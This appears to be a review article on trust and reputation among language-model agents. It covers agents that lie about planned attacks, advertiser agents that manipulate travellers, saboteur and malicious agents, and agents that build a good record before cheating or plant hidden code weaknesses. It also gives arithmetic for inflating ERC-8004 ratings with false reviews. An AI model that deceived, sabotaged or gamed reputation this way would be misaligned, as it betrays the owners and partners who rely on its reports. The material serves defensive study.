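*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies gossip among agents that are all self-interested, and criticizes RepuNet for starting with some altruistic agents. This matters because, as with image scoring, defectors may win if too few agents are willing to cooperate at the start.

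### Knowing who lies without being able to leave

Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, placed 20 agents running on GPT-5 mini in a fixed network for up to 40 turns. Each agent had about five neighbours, which it could not change. Each agent owns polluting industry, green industry and military forces, all counted in blocks. Polluting industry uses up a shared biosphere, and so do military blocks if an agent has more of them than green ones. If the biosphere runs out, everyone loses.

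An agent can attack one neighbour per turn and wins if it has more military blocks. If an agent with eight military blocks attacks one with five, each loses five, and the attacker can use its remaining three to seize up to three blocks of industry. An agent with no industry left is out of the game. Bhandary and colleagues told the agents that green industry could restore the biosphere, when it could only slow the damage.

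Each of the first 96 runs had different starting conditions. In half of them, agents could see how many blocks their neighbours had. Showing this information nearly tripled the number of attacks, yet the share of the biosphere left at the end rose from 3.5% to 22.6%. Average survival was 55% either way.

When agents had no information about their neighbours, 39 of the 48 runs ended with the biosphere exhausted, which is a loss for everyone under the rules. Counting those runs as having no survivors would put the survival rate at 19% at most, so the higher reported figure must include agents that were still in the game when the biosphere ran out.

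Fighting destroys military blocks and eliminates agents that would otherwise have built more industry. The extra attacks may have protected the biosphere by leaving fewer agents to use it up, so a better-preserved biosphere does not mean that the agents showed restraint.

#### Announcing an attack and doing something else

In the next set of runs, agents could see their neighbours' blocks, and most could also announce whom they would attack next turn, if anyone. Announcements reduced the share of runs that ended in extinction from 40% to 7%. But individual agents' survival rate fell from 65% to 35%, and attacks rose slightly, from 303 to 334 per run.

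Bhandary and colleagues then compared about 18,700 announcements with what the agents did. Even when nobody had told the agents they could lie, 44% of announcements were false, and this rose to 65% when they had explicit permission. In most false announcements, the agent made a threat and then either did not carry it out or attacked a different target. Promising peace and then attacking accounted for only about 0.4% to 2% of announcements.

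The 44% figure probably overstates deliberate lying. An agent announces its plan one turn before it acts, and by then its target may have built up forces or lost the industry worth stealing. This measure counts a change of plan as a lie even when the agent had a sensible reason for it. The rise to 65% is better evidence of deception, because permission to lie should not affect how often plans change for honest reasons.

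In some runs, agents also saw a record of how truthful each neighbour had been. Each cell gives the share of the biosphere preserved, followed by the share of agents that survived.

| | No mention of lying | Permission to lie |
|---|---|---|
| No record of truthfulness | 40%, 26% | 46%, 40% |
| Record of truthfulness | 54%, 32% | 61%, 47% |

The record improved both outcomes, and no run that included it ended in extinction. Broken promises of peace became rarer, but the overall rate of lying barely changed. Perhaps agents protected themselves better by ignoring neighbours with a bad record, but this gave those neighbours no reason to become honest. A liar could not lose its neighbours, and they could punish it only by attacking. An agent would also have had to work out for itself that others could see its record.

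This suggests that information about liars can be useful even when agents cannot exclude them, but it may not stop the lying. The game differs from RepuNet's in too many ways for a direct comparison. A better test would give the same agents the same records twice, once with fixed neighbours and once with the freedom to drop them.

More information did not always improve behaviour either. In another experiment, when the biosphere started at its highest level, agents that could see how much remained preserved 57% of it, compared with 73% for agents that could not. The study's abstract reports the reverse. Knowing that there was plenty left may have made the agents less careful.

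### Refusing bad advice and following it later

The agents in *CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) did not know who was hostile, whereas those in the sustainability game knew which neighbour had lied to them. In a simplified New York City, 150 travellers try to reach their destinations while 100 advertisers try to persuade them to pass billboards. Travellers also give each other advice, so a traveller that ignored everyone would lose useful help.

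Sinha and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake. Gullibility is the share of advertisers' suggestions that a traveller follows on its next move. Over-refusal is the share of other travellers' helpful suggestions that it does not follow. The second measure slightly overstates the mistake, since a traveller may turn down good advice because it already has a better route.

All the agents started with the same small model, Qwen3-4B. Over ten rounds, Sinha and colleagues trained them on examples of good and bad behaviour from the previous round's journeys. Throughout, travellers rejected more than 90% of the advertisers' suggestions on the next move. Later versions followed more of the helpful advice, so training did not just make them distrust everyone. The share of travellers that reached their destinations rose from 46.0% to 57.3%.

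Yet even in the safest round, 70.7% of travellers passed a billboard at some point. Repeated attempts can produce a result like this even if travellers are rarely fooled. If a traveller follows one hostile suggestion in ten, and each attempt is independent, there is a 72% chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds.

In a later analysis of 1,500 journeys, 84.6% of travellers that rejected their first hostile suggestion still ended up manipulated. Travellers passed a billboard in 56.6% of cases when they met advertisers only once, and in 94.8% when they met them several times. Part of this difference may arise because a traveller that wanders for longer meets advertisers more often and also passes more places.

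The 56.6% is surprisingly high if travellers reject over 90% of suggestions. Some may have followed the advice later, and others may have passed a billboard by chance. A run without advertisers would have shown how often that happens.

The training taught travellers how to treat advice in general, which is different from remembering who gave it. A traveller that judges every suggestion afresh gives a persistent advertiser many chances, but one that could recognise the advertiser after its first bad suggestion could ignore the later ones. Remembering individuals would help less against 100 advertisers that each tried once.

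### Scoring agents with separate software

An owner can use separate software to score the agents instead of relying on each agent's judgement. The main difficulty is finding evidence to base the scores on. TRAVOS compared a witness's reports with what happened later, but many teams of language-model agents never find out whether an answer was right.

#### Scores from a model's attention

*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses evidence from inside a language model as it reads a message. This evidence comes from the model's attention heads, the components that determine how much each part of the text affects the model's next step. He, Dai and colleagues measure how strongly each head responds to the message and average the results across the model's layers, which gives 32 numbers per message for Llama-3.1-8B.

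They feed these numbers into six simple statistical models, each of which estimates the probability of one fault. The faults are factual error, contradiction, irrelevance, bias, lack of clarity and poor writing. To train these models, He and colleagues built a set of more than 20,000 messages, in which each bad message had exactly one fault. The system blocks a message if any probability is above a threshold, which they set by maximising

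(bad messages blocked + good messages accepted) − (good messages blocked + bad messages accepted),

where each term is a proportion of the good or bad messages. Since every message is either blocked or accepted, this equals twice the difference between the share of bad messages blocked and the share of good ones blocked.

The system also keeps a record for each agent. If it flags more than 80% of an agent's messages over the latest 20 questions, it removes the agent. The table gives results for four agents connected in a chain, answering general knowledge questions that require several steps of reasoning. The first column gives the attack's success rate. The other columns can be compared with the last, which gives the error rate without an attack.

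| | Messages altered in transit | Agent's instructions altered | Errors added to output | Misleading messages | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90.3% | 64.4% | 62.6% | 74.6% | 34.3% |
| Blocking messages | 20.8% | 42.3% | 40.9% | 47.2% | 36.2% |
| Removing agents | 1.8% | 41.5% | 39.7% | 45.3% | 36.2% |

Removing agents worked much better than blocking messages against the first attack, but made little difference against the other three. There was less room for improvement in those three, because the agents got about 36% of questions wrong even without an attack. In the first attack, someone else alters an agent's messages in transit, so the removed agent may be honest. Removing it still protects the group, but other groups should not rely on its record.

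The system found every malicious agent in these tests and removed no honest ones. An agent that mixed good and bad messages would be harder to catch. Suppose the system flags 85% of bad messages and 8% of good ones, close to its rates in the tests. If three quarters of an agent's messages are bad, the system will flag about 66% of its messages on average, below the 80% needed to remove it.

The method needs labelled examples for training and a model whose attention the owner can inspect, but it does not need the right answer to the current question. When the factual score is uncertain, it has another model search the web. None of this would help much with a well-written lie about a private fact, such as whether a supplier has run out of stock.

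#### A memory of who was right

Feng, Yang and Poria (2026), in *Σ-Mem*, assume that someone eventually reveals which agents were right. Their system keeps a record for each agent that depends on the type of task. It represents each task as a list of numbers, so it can calculate how similar two tasks are. We can write an agent's score for the current task as

score = η × [sum over past tasks of γ^age × result × similarity²],

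where the result is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Age is the number of tasks since then, γ is a forgetting factor between 0 and 1, and η sets the size of each update.

For example, suppose an agent got a programming task wrong and then got its latest task, in mathematics, right. Let γ be 0.9 and η be 1. If a new task has a similarity of 0.9 to the mathematics task and 0.3 to the programming task, the agent's score is 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.09, or about 0.73. If the similarities are swapped, the score is 0.09 − 0.9 × 0.81, or about −0.64.

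A second record tracks which agents tend to be right or wrong together. If two agents often make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two that err independently. A central model then chooses which agent's answer to use, and the system adjusts its internal calculations based on each agent's record.

Feng and colleagues tested this with three agents that specialised in mathematics, fact-finding and programming, and changed which agent was reliable. In the test with the greatest change, the smallest central model chose a correct answer 46.22% of the time without the memory and 71.10% with it. The largest improved from 70.99% to 76.95%.

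When half of the history favoured one agent and half favoured another, the memory made four of the five central models worse. The largest model fell from 68.94% to 65.96%. Feng and colleagues argue that the memory accurately recorded ambiguous evidence. That may be true, but the owner still gets worse answers, and a cheat could create such ambiguity deliberately by alternating good and bad conduct.

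On six sets of unfamiliar questions, choosing an agent by its record alone gave the right answer about 60.7% of the time, compared with 59.1% for majority voting. The advantage is small, but this method can choose an agent before any agent has answered, so the owner only has to pay for one answer. Accuracy also rose as the system received the results of more past tasks.

Unlike attention-based trust, Σ-Mem needs the correct answers, though only after each decision. The tested agents differed in ability but did not try to deceive, so the results show that Σ-Mem can find competent agents but not whether it can detect dishonest ones.

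#### Judging answers before counting reputations

When agents debate a question and combine their views into one answer, the correct answer may never become known. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *MiniRep* that older reputation systems do not carry over to such debates, because the owner sees only the group's final answer and cannot tell what each agent contributed.

They also show how a good reputation can mislead. Ten agents look for the centre of a circle, which is at (3, −1). Three with excellent records falsely report (3, 1), and the other seven give the right answer. If the three have more combined weight than the seven, the group's answer is wrong.

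MiniRep therefore judges each answer before deciding how much the agent's past record should count. It checks

- how well the answer agrees with the others, without treating several copies of one model as independent sources
- whether a small language model thinks the answer is correct
- whether the response shows signs of manipulation, such as trying to override instructions

It combines these judgements with each agent's record, selects seven of the ten agents and takes a weighted vote. It then updates each agent's long-term quality, recent quality and history of suspicious behaviour. None of these steps requires the right answer.

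Zhang and colleagues compared MiniRep with seven other methods, including majority voting, EigenTrust and the Beta system. Three of the ten agents were malicious. The researchers tried seven attacks, varying the group of models and which agents the attacker controlled, for a total of 112 combinations per type of task. The table compares MiniRep with whichever other method did best.

| | Best other method, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best other method, attacked | MiniRep, attacked |
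|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 59.25% | 66.75% | 54.37% | 61.95% |
| Programming | 79.50% | 77.75% | 77.92% | 78.15% |
| Labelling emotions exactly | 21.50% | 21.75% | 19.59% | 21.16% |

MiniRep's substantial gain in mathematics may have little to do with reputation. It led by 7.5 points without attacks and by about the same margin under attack. Attacks lowered its score by 4.8 points on average, and lowered that of the next-best method under attack, the Beta system, by at most 4.9. MiniRep probably did better mainly because its small language model helped it pick out correct answers, a check the other methods lacked.

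In eight programming tests, attackers built a good record before they began to cheat. MiniRep beat the best other method in five of these tests, by one to three points, and tied in two. This is much better than the fixed warm-up defence, which had made groups more vulnerable to this kind of attacker. But the agents in the MiniRep tests did not read each other's answers, so an attacker could not persuade the honest agents. MiniRep also relies on knowing which agents run on the same model, and on honest agents agreeing more with the truth than with a shared mistake.

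### Distrusting the right agent and still failing to agree

A good score is useful only if the agents act on it sensibly. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, using negotiations among five agents, one of which secretly wanted the talks to fail. In each game, the agents had up to 15 rounds to settle five issues, such as a project's budget and location, and a deal needed four of the five votes. There was always at least one deal good enough for all four honest agents, so they could pass it without the saboteur.

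The same agents played 20 games together. Between games, each agent kept only a trust score for each of the others, which it calculated in one of three ways. In the first, the language model counted good and bad behaviour, and the Beta formula turned the counts into a score. In the second, the model followed a list of five measures, such as how often an agent's vote had blocked a deal. In the third, the model chose its own criteria.

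The main test included two hard bargainers among the honest agents. By the fifth game, the scoring methods gave the saboteur the lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments. The Beta method was the most reliable across models. But when agents received the scores without advice on how to use them, agreement did not rise significantly in any test.

The table shows how often Grok-4.1-Fast agents reached a deal in a second test, in which one of the four honest agents was a hard bargainer. Without trust scores, they reached a deal in 45.5% of games.

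| | Beta formula | Fixed measures | Model's own criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores without advice | 35.5% | 37.0% | 45.0% |
| The same scores, with advice | 66.0% | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| Advice from the first game onwards | 68.5% | 58.0% | 68.5% |

Agents in the second row received the same scores that others had formed without advice, so their gains of 16.5 to 30.5 points come from using the scores better. Sarker and colleagues call the value that goes unused without advice the "trust-agreement gap". Advice alone was not enough, since agents with the advice agreed in 49.0% of games when every score was 0.5 and in 55.5% when the scores were random.

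The agents' written reasoning suggests why accurate scores had so little effect. Because a deal needed four votes, one honest agent could block it by voting no with the saboteur. Some honest agents trusted the proposer but held out for better terms because many rounds remained. Others expected the saboteur to vote no and concluded that the deal would fail, although it could have passed without the saboteur's vote.

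Sarker and colleagues had told the hard bargainers to hold out, so the experiment partly created the problem. The results also varied by model. Gemini-2.5-Flash agents identified the saboteur very well but gained much less from the advice, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents reached a deal in 94.5% of games without any trust scores.

The agents could not expel the saboteur. If they had expelled it, and a deal then needed three of the four remaining votes, a single honest agent could no longer have blocked a deal. But they might have expelled the wrong agent. When Gemini agents used the fixed measures and voted on a proposal from an agent they distrusted, that agent was usually an honest hard bargainer, not the saboteur.

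## Identity records, credentials and deposits for agents that have never met (2025 and 2026)

The negotiating agents in the last study had 20 games to learn about each other, but an agent that meets a stranger on an open network may have no such history. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compared six things that such an agent could rely on.

Suppose a law firm's agent needs a translation of a confidential contract, and finds a translation agent that it has never used.

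| Basis for trust | What it can establish | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Credential from someone else (a "brief") | A professional body has certified the translator | The issuer is careless or dishonest, or the credential outlasts the agent's good work |
| The agent's own claim | Which languages it offers and when it is available | The agent exaggerates, or its language model is wrong about its own abilities |
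| Cryptographic proof | The agent ran a particular program on the contract | The program translates badly |
| Deposit (a "stake") | The agent will lose money if an arbitrator finds it at fault | Cheating pays more than the deposit, or nobody notices it |
| Reputation | Earlier customers were satisfied | Accomplices wrote the ratings, or the agent is new and has none |
| Limits on its actions (a "constraint") | The agent can read this contract and nothing else | The barrier has a flaw, or the agent does harm within its limits |

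Proof covers several techniques besides digital signatures. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that can attest which program it ran. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was correct without revealing the data behind it, but producing one can take a lot of computing power.

A deposit deters cheating only if an agent expects to lose more than it gains. If an agent can gain $100 by cheating and customers catch half of all cheats, the agent loses half its deposit on average each time, so the deposit must exceed $200. Even a deposit that large won't deter an attacker that wants to cause damage and doesn't mind losing the money. Like entry fees, large deposits exclude honest agents whose owners have little money.

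Hu and Rong conclude that no single basis for trust is enough, and suggest asking for more evidence as the possible harm grows. An agent could read public data based only on its own claims about itself. To make small, reversible payments, it would need signed instructions and a small deposit. Actions with serious consequences would require proofs or several independent checks, and life-critical ones would also need human oversight. They base this advice on a comparison of designs, not an experiment.

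### What a published description proves

Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol, each agent publishes an AgentCard, a file that lists its identity, skills and contact details, usually at a standard web address. Web certificates and login credentials help two agents identify each other, but the protocol does not test whether an agent has the skills on its card. These checks may be enough for a company that keeps a list of approved partners, but they give an agent little reason to rely on a stranger.

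De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed a remedy based on Ethereum, a blockchain. A blockchain is a shared public record that many computers maintain, so no single company can rewrite it. Their proposal has three registries:

- an identity registry, which gives each agent a permanent number and links it to a description
- a reputation registry, where customers post ratings
- a validation registry, where independent checkers post verdicts on an agent's work

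The first two registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. The blockchain software company Alchemy reports that the developers withdrew the validation registry for rework. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found no working copy of it on any of the three blockchains by 13 May.

| | What the software checks | What it only records |
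|---|---|---|
| AgentCard | The connection and login credentials | Skills and policies |
| Identity registry | Whoever changes an entry has authority over it, and the agent controls any new payment account it names | The agent's description, services and identities on other blockchains |
| Reputation registry | The reviewer's account is not the agent's registered owner or operator | The rating, what it measures and any evidence of a deal |
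| Validation registry (withdrawn) | The verdict comes from the checker that the agent named | Whether the verdict is right |

An agent can also choose to prove that it controls a web address by placing a file there, according to Chain.Love's *ERC-8004*, the documentation for a version of the software.

The rules for ratings became looser before the launch. In an earlier Ethereum specification, scores ran from 0 to 100 and an agent had to authorise a customer before the customer could rate it, so a dishonest agent could have withheld authorisation from customers it planned to cheat. Under the rules that took effect, any account except the agent's own can rate it with almost any number and without evidence of a deal.

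Owners can also sell an identity. The software then clears the payment account, so the new owner has to prove control of their own account, but the ratings stay with the identity. A cheat could therefore buy a good record instead of earning one. Hu and Rong recommend reassessing an agent whenever its owner or underlying model changes.

### Many registrations and few real customers

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

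| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings without proof of payment or a link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as likely false identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid ratings after removal of the flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

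The number of registrations is a poor guide to the number of working agents. On Ethereum, 53% of identities had no link to a description. Some companies legitimately registered thousands of identities to hand out to customers, but the customers may not have used them. A separate analysis of Ethereum, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, found that about 95% of agents had no clients. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) also describes early adoption as mostly registration, with little operation.

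The ratings are hard to compare because reviewers label them as they like and no label has a fixed scale. On Ethereum, some reviewers using the label "review" seem to have scored out of 5 and others out of 100, so an agent with one perfect score of each kind would average 52.5. On Base, some reviewers used the rating field to record revenue.

A single false rating can also move an average to almost any value. To move the average of n ratings from m to a target τ, an attacker submits

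false rating = (n + 1) × τ − n × m.

If an agent has nine ratings that average 95, a tenth rating of −855 brings its average to 0. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would stop this, but an attacker could still submit several ratings. On each blockchain, the median agent needed one extra rating of 100 to reach an average of 90. The median cost of submitting a rating was $0.055 on Ethereum and $0.0027 on Base.

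This attack works only if the agent reading the ratings counts those from the attacker's accounts. The registry's averaging function requires the agent to name the reviewers it wants to count, so an agent that names only reviewers it already trusts is protected. But a newcomer doesn't know any reviewers it can trust, and the services that were supposed to rate reviewers did not yet exist when Xiong and colleagues did their study.

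The figures for false identities are less certain than the others. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts traced back to the same source of money. One person with many accounts would produce this pattern, but so might a company that set up accounts for its customers. In the largest groups, the reviewers also worked through long lists of agents, giving the same scores and labels, which looks automated. One reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times.

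The flagged reviewers' motives are also unclear. Among agents that had other ratings too, ratings from flagged reviewers raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain. If every group had only been promoting its own agents, we would expect scores to rise on both. Xiong and colleagues did not investigate whether anyone lost money because of the ratings.

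They recommend giving each label a fixed scale, using medians instead of averages, limiting each reviewer's influence, and tying ratings to payments. This last measure would make false ratings more expensive, but probably not by much, since colluders that trade with each other would lose only the transaction fees.

### Authority that grows with an agent's record

Tomašev and colleagues propose three ways to implement reputation when AI agents delegate tasks. The first is an unalterable ledger of completed tasks, with their results, costs and deadlines. They warn that an agent could still inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

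For example, suppose agents A and B both complete 99% of easy tasks correctly, but A completes only 50% of hard ones and B completes 90%. If A accepts only easy tasks and B only hard ones, the ledger shows 99% success for A and 90% for B. A customer who relied on those figures would give a hard task to A, which is much worse at hard tasks.

The second way is to use signed credentials from other agents, each for a particular skill, such as translating legal documents. This helps with the problem of easy tasks if the credentials are specific enough and their issuers are honest. The third is to score how an agent works, including how clearly it explains its reasoning and whether it follows safety rules. But as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, a language model's written reasoning does not always match what happens inside the model.

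An agent's record would then determine its authority. An agent with little trust would face limits on the value of its transactions and mandatory oversight, while one with a high reputation would work with minimal intervention. If an agent's reputation dropped suddenly, the system would cancel its permissions at once. An agent delegating part of a task could pass on only the permissions needed for that part.

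This arrangement makes a good reputation more valuable, which gives agents a reason to behave well. But an agent could also build a good reputation in order to cheat once supervision relaxes. Hu and Rong would let reputation affect an agent's ranking and how often others check it, but never replace basic safeguards. Tomašev and colleagues partly agree, since they would not rely on standing permissions in high-stakes work such as healthcare. There, an agent would receive access only for the current task, with human approval where appropriate.

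They also propose that the agent doing the work pay a deposit, before starting, into an account that neither side controls. The work counts as good unless the customer challenges it within a set period and puts up a matching deposit. If software cannot settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money. Requiring a deposit from both sides discourages frivolous complaints, but a customer that cannot afford one cannot challenge bad work.

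In a chain of delegation, where A hires B and B hires C, A has no contract with C and may not be able to inspect its work. B therefore checks C's work and sends A a signed statement of the result. A must then judge whether B is a good checker as well as a good worker. Tomašev and colleagues present all this as a framework and do not test it.

### Permissions tied to a trust score

Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, give an exact rule for turning trust into permissions. They were responding to Xu and colleagues' finding that agents leak more to those they trust. They are concerned about an agent that stays cooperative while its information becomes unreliable, which a score based on cooperation alone would miss.

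Their system keeps five scores for each agent, which they call layers: the reliability of its information, its behaviour, whether it keeps to its role, its accountability to others, and its compliance with institutional rules. Each score resembles the Beta system's, with forgetting, but a failed check counts more than a passed one. If an agent passes a proportion ρ of its checks and each failure counts ω times as much as a success, its score settles around

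ρ / [ρ + ω(1 − ρ)].

With ω at 3, an agent that passes 90% of checks settles at 0.75, and one that passes 30% settles at about 0.13.

A low score in one layer then reduces the scores in the layers that depend on it:

effective score = own score × product over earlier layers of [1 − dependence × (1 − earlier layer's score)],

where dependence is between 0 and 1. The system combines the five effective scores using

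overall trust = [sum over layers of weight × (effective score)^p]^(1/p),

where p is negative. The more negative p is, the closer the result comes to the lowest of the five scores. The system also gives more weight to layers that have recently caused harm.

Suppose the other four layers each depend on reliable information to a degree of 0.5 but not on each other, the weights are equal, and p is −6. The table shows what happens when the agent's information becomes unreliable but the agent passes every other kind of check as often as before.

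| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Score for reliable information | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Effective score in each other layer | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Simple average of the five original scores | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Overall trust | 0.67 | 0.16 |

An agent may use a tool only while its overall trust is above the tool's threshold and its score is high enough in each layer the tool requires. With a threshold of 0.55, the agent in the example would lose access, but it would keep access under a rule based on the simple average. The system recalculates the scores after every step, so no permission is permanent.

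Nipu and colleagues tested this in a numerical simulation of a single agent, without running a language model. After 80 steps, the agent's chance of passing a check on its information fell from about 90% to 30%, while its behaviour stayed good. The system withdrew the permission an average of 3.1 steps later over 400 runs. They also tested 20,000 random sets of scores, and none violated the bounds they had proved for overall trust. This confirms the arithmetic but is not evidence about real agents.

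The quick response may also mean that honest agents lose their permission after failing a few checks by chance. With the settings used, three steps would lower the average score for reliable information only from 0.75 to about 0.68, so overall trust was probably just above the threshold before anything went wrong. Nipu and colleagues do not give the rate of such mistakes.

The rule improves on a single score when one kind of evidence turns bad, but the proof that a compromised agent loses its permissions also depends on the checks detecting the problem. An agent that lied only about matters nobody checked would keep high scores in all five layers.

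### Whether proof can replace reputation

If an agent could check every result, it would have little need to know who produced it. A customer that receives a valid proof of a calculation can accept the answer from a stranger or even a known cheat. Creating false identities would gain a cheat nothing, because a wrong answer would fail a sound test however many accounts submitted it. Newcomers would also compete on equal terms. The ratings that Xiong and colleagues collected make checking results an attractive alternative.

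Tomašev and colleagues suggest extending this to larger jobs by having an agent keep dividing a task until it can check each part, for example with automated tests or a mathematical proof. This suits programming and calculation, but they acknowledge that open-ended research is hard to verify and that people can disagree about subjective work even with detailed criteria.

The main objection is that a proof covers only the property someone chose to prove. Hu and Rong write that "proofs guarantee integrity, not alignment", meaning that an agent can correctly prove that it followed a harmful policy. They give a similar warning about the Agent Payments Protocol, in which a signed mandate shows that a user authorised a purchase but not that the agent chose a sensible product. Proof of identity is weaker still. It helps a victim find the culprit but does not show that an agent is competent or honest.

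A result can also pass every test and still do harm. Tomašev and colleagues describe an agent that delivers working code with a hidden weakness that it can exploit later. Another agent might complete a task correctly while stealing the data it received. More tests might expose the weakness, but no test of the finished work would reveal the theft.

Reputation doesn't prove honest intent either, since a seller can be honest on cheap deals and cheat on expensive ones. But a record can reveal problems that are hard to specify in advance, such as poor judgement on open-ended work or a weakness discovered months later. Proof is the better basis for trust when a customer can state exactly what it wants and check the result. Otherwise, the customer still needs a record from reviewers it has reason to believe, and limits on what the agent can access in case that record is wrong.
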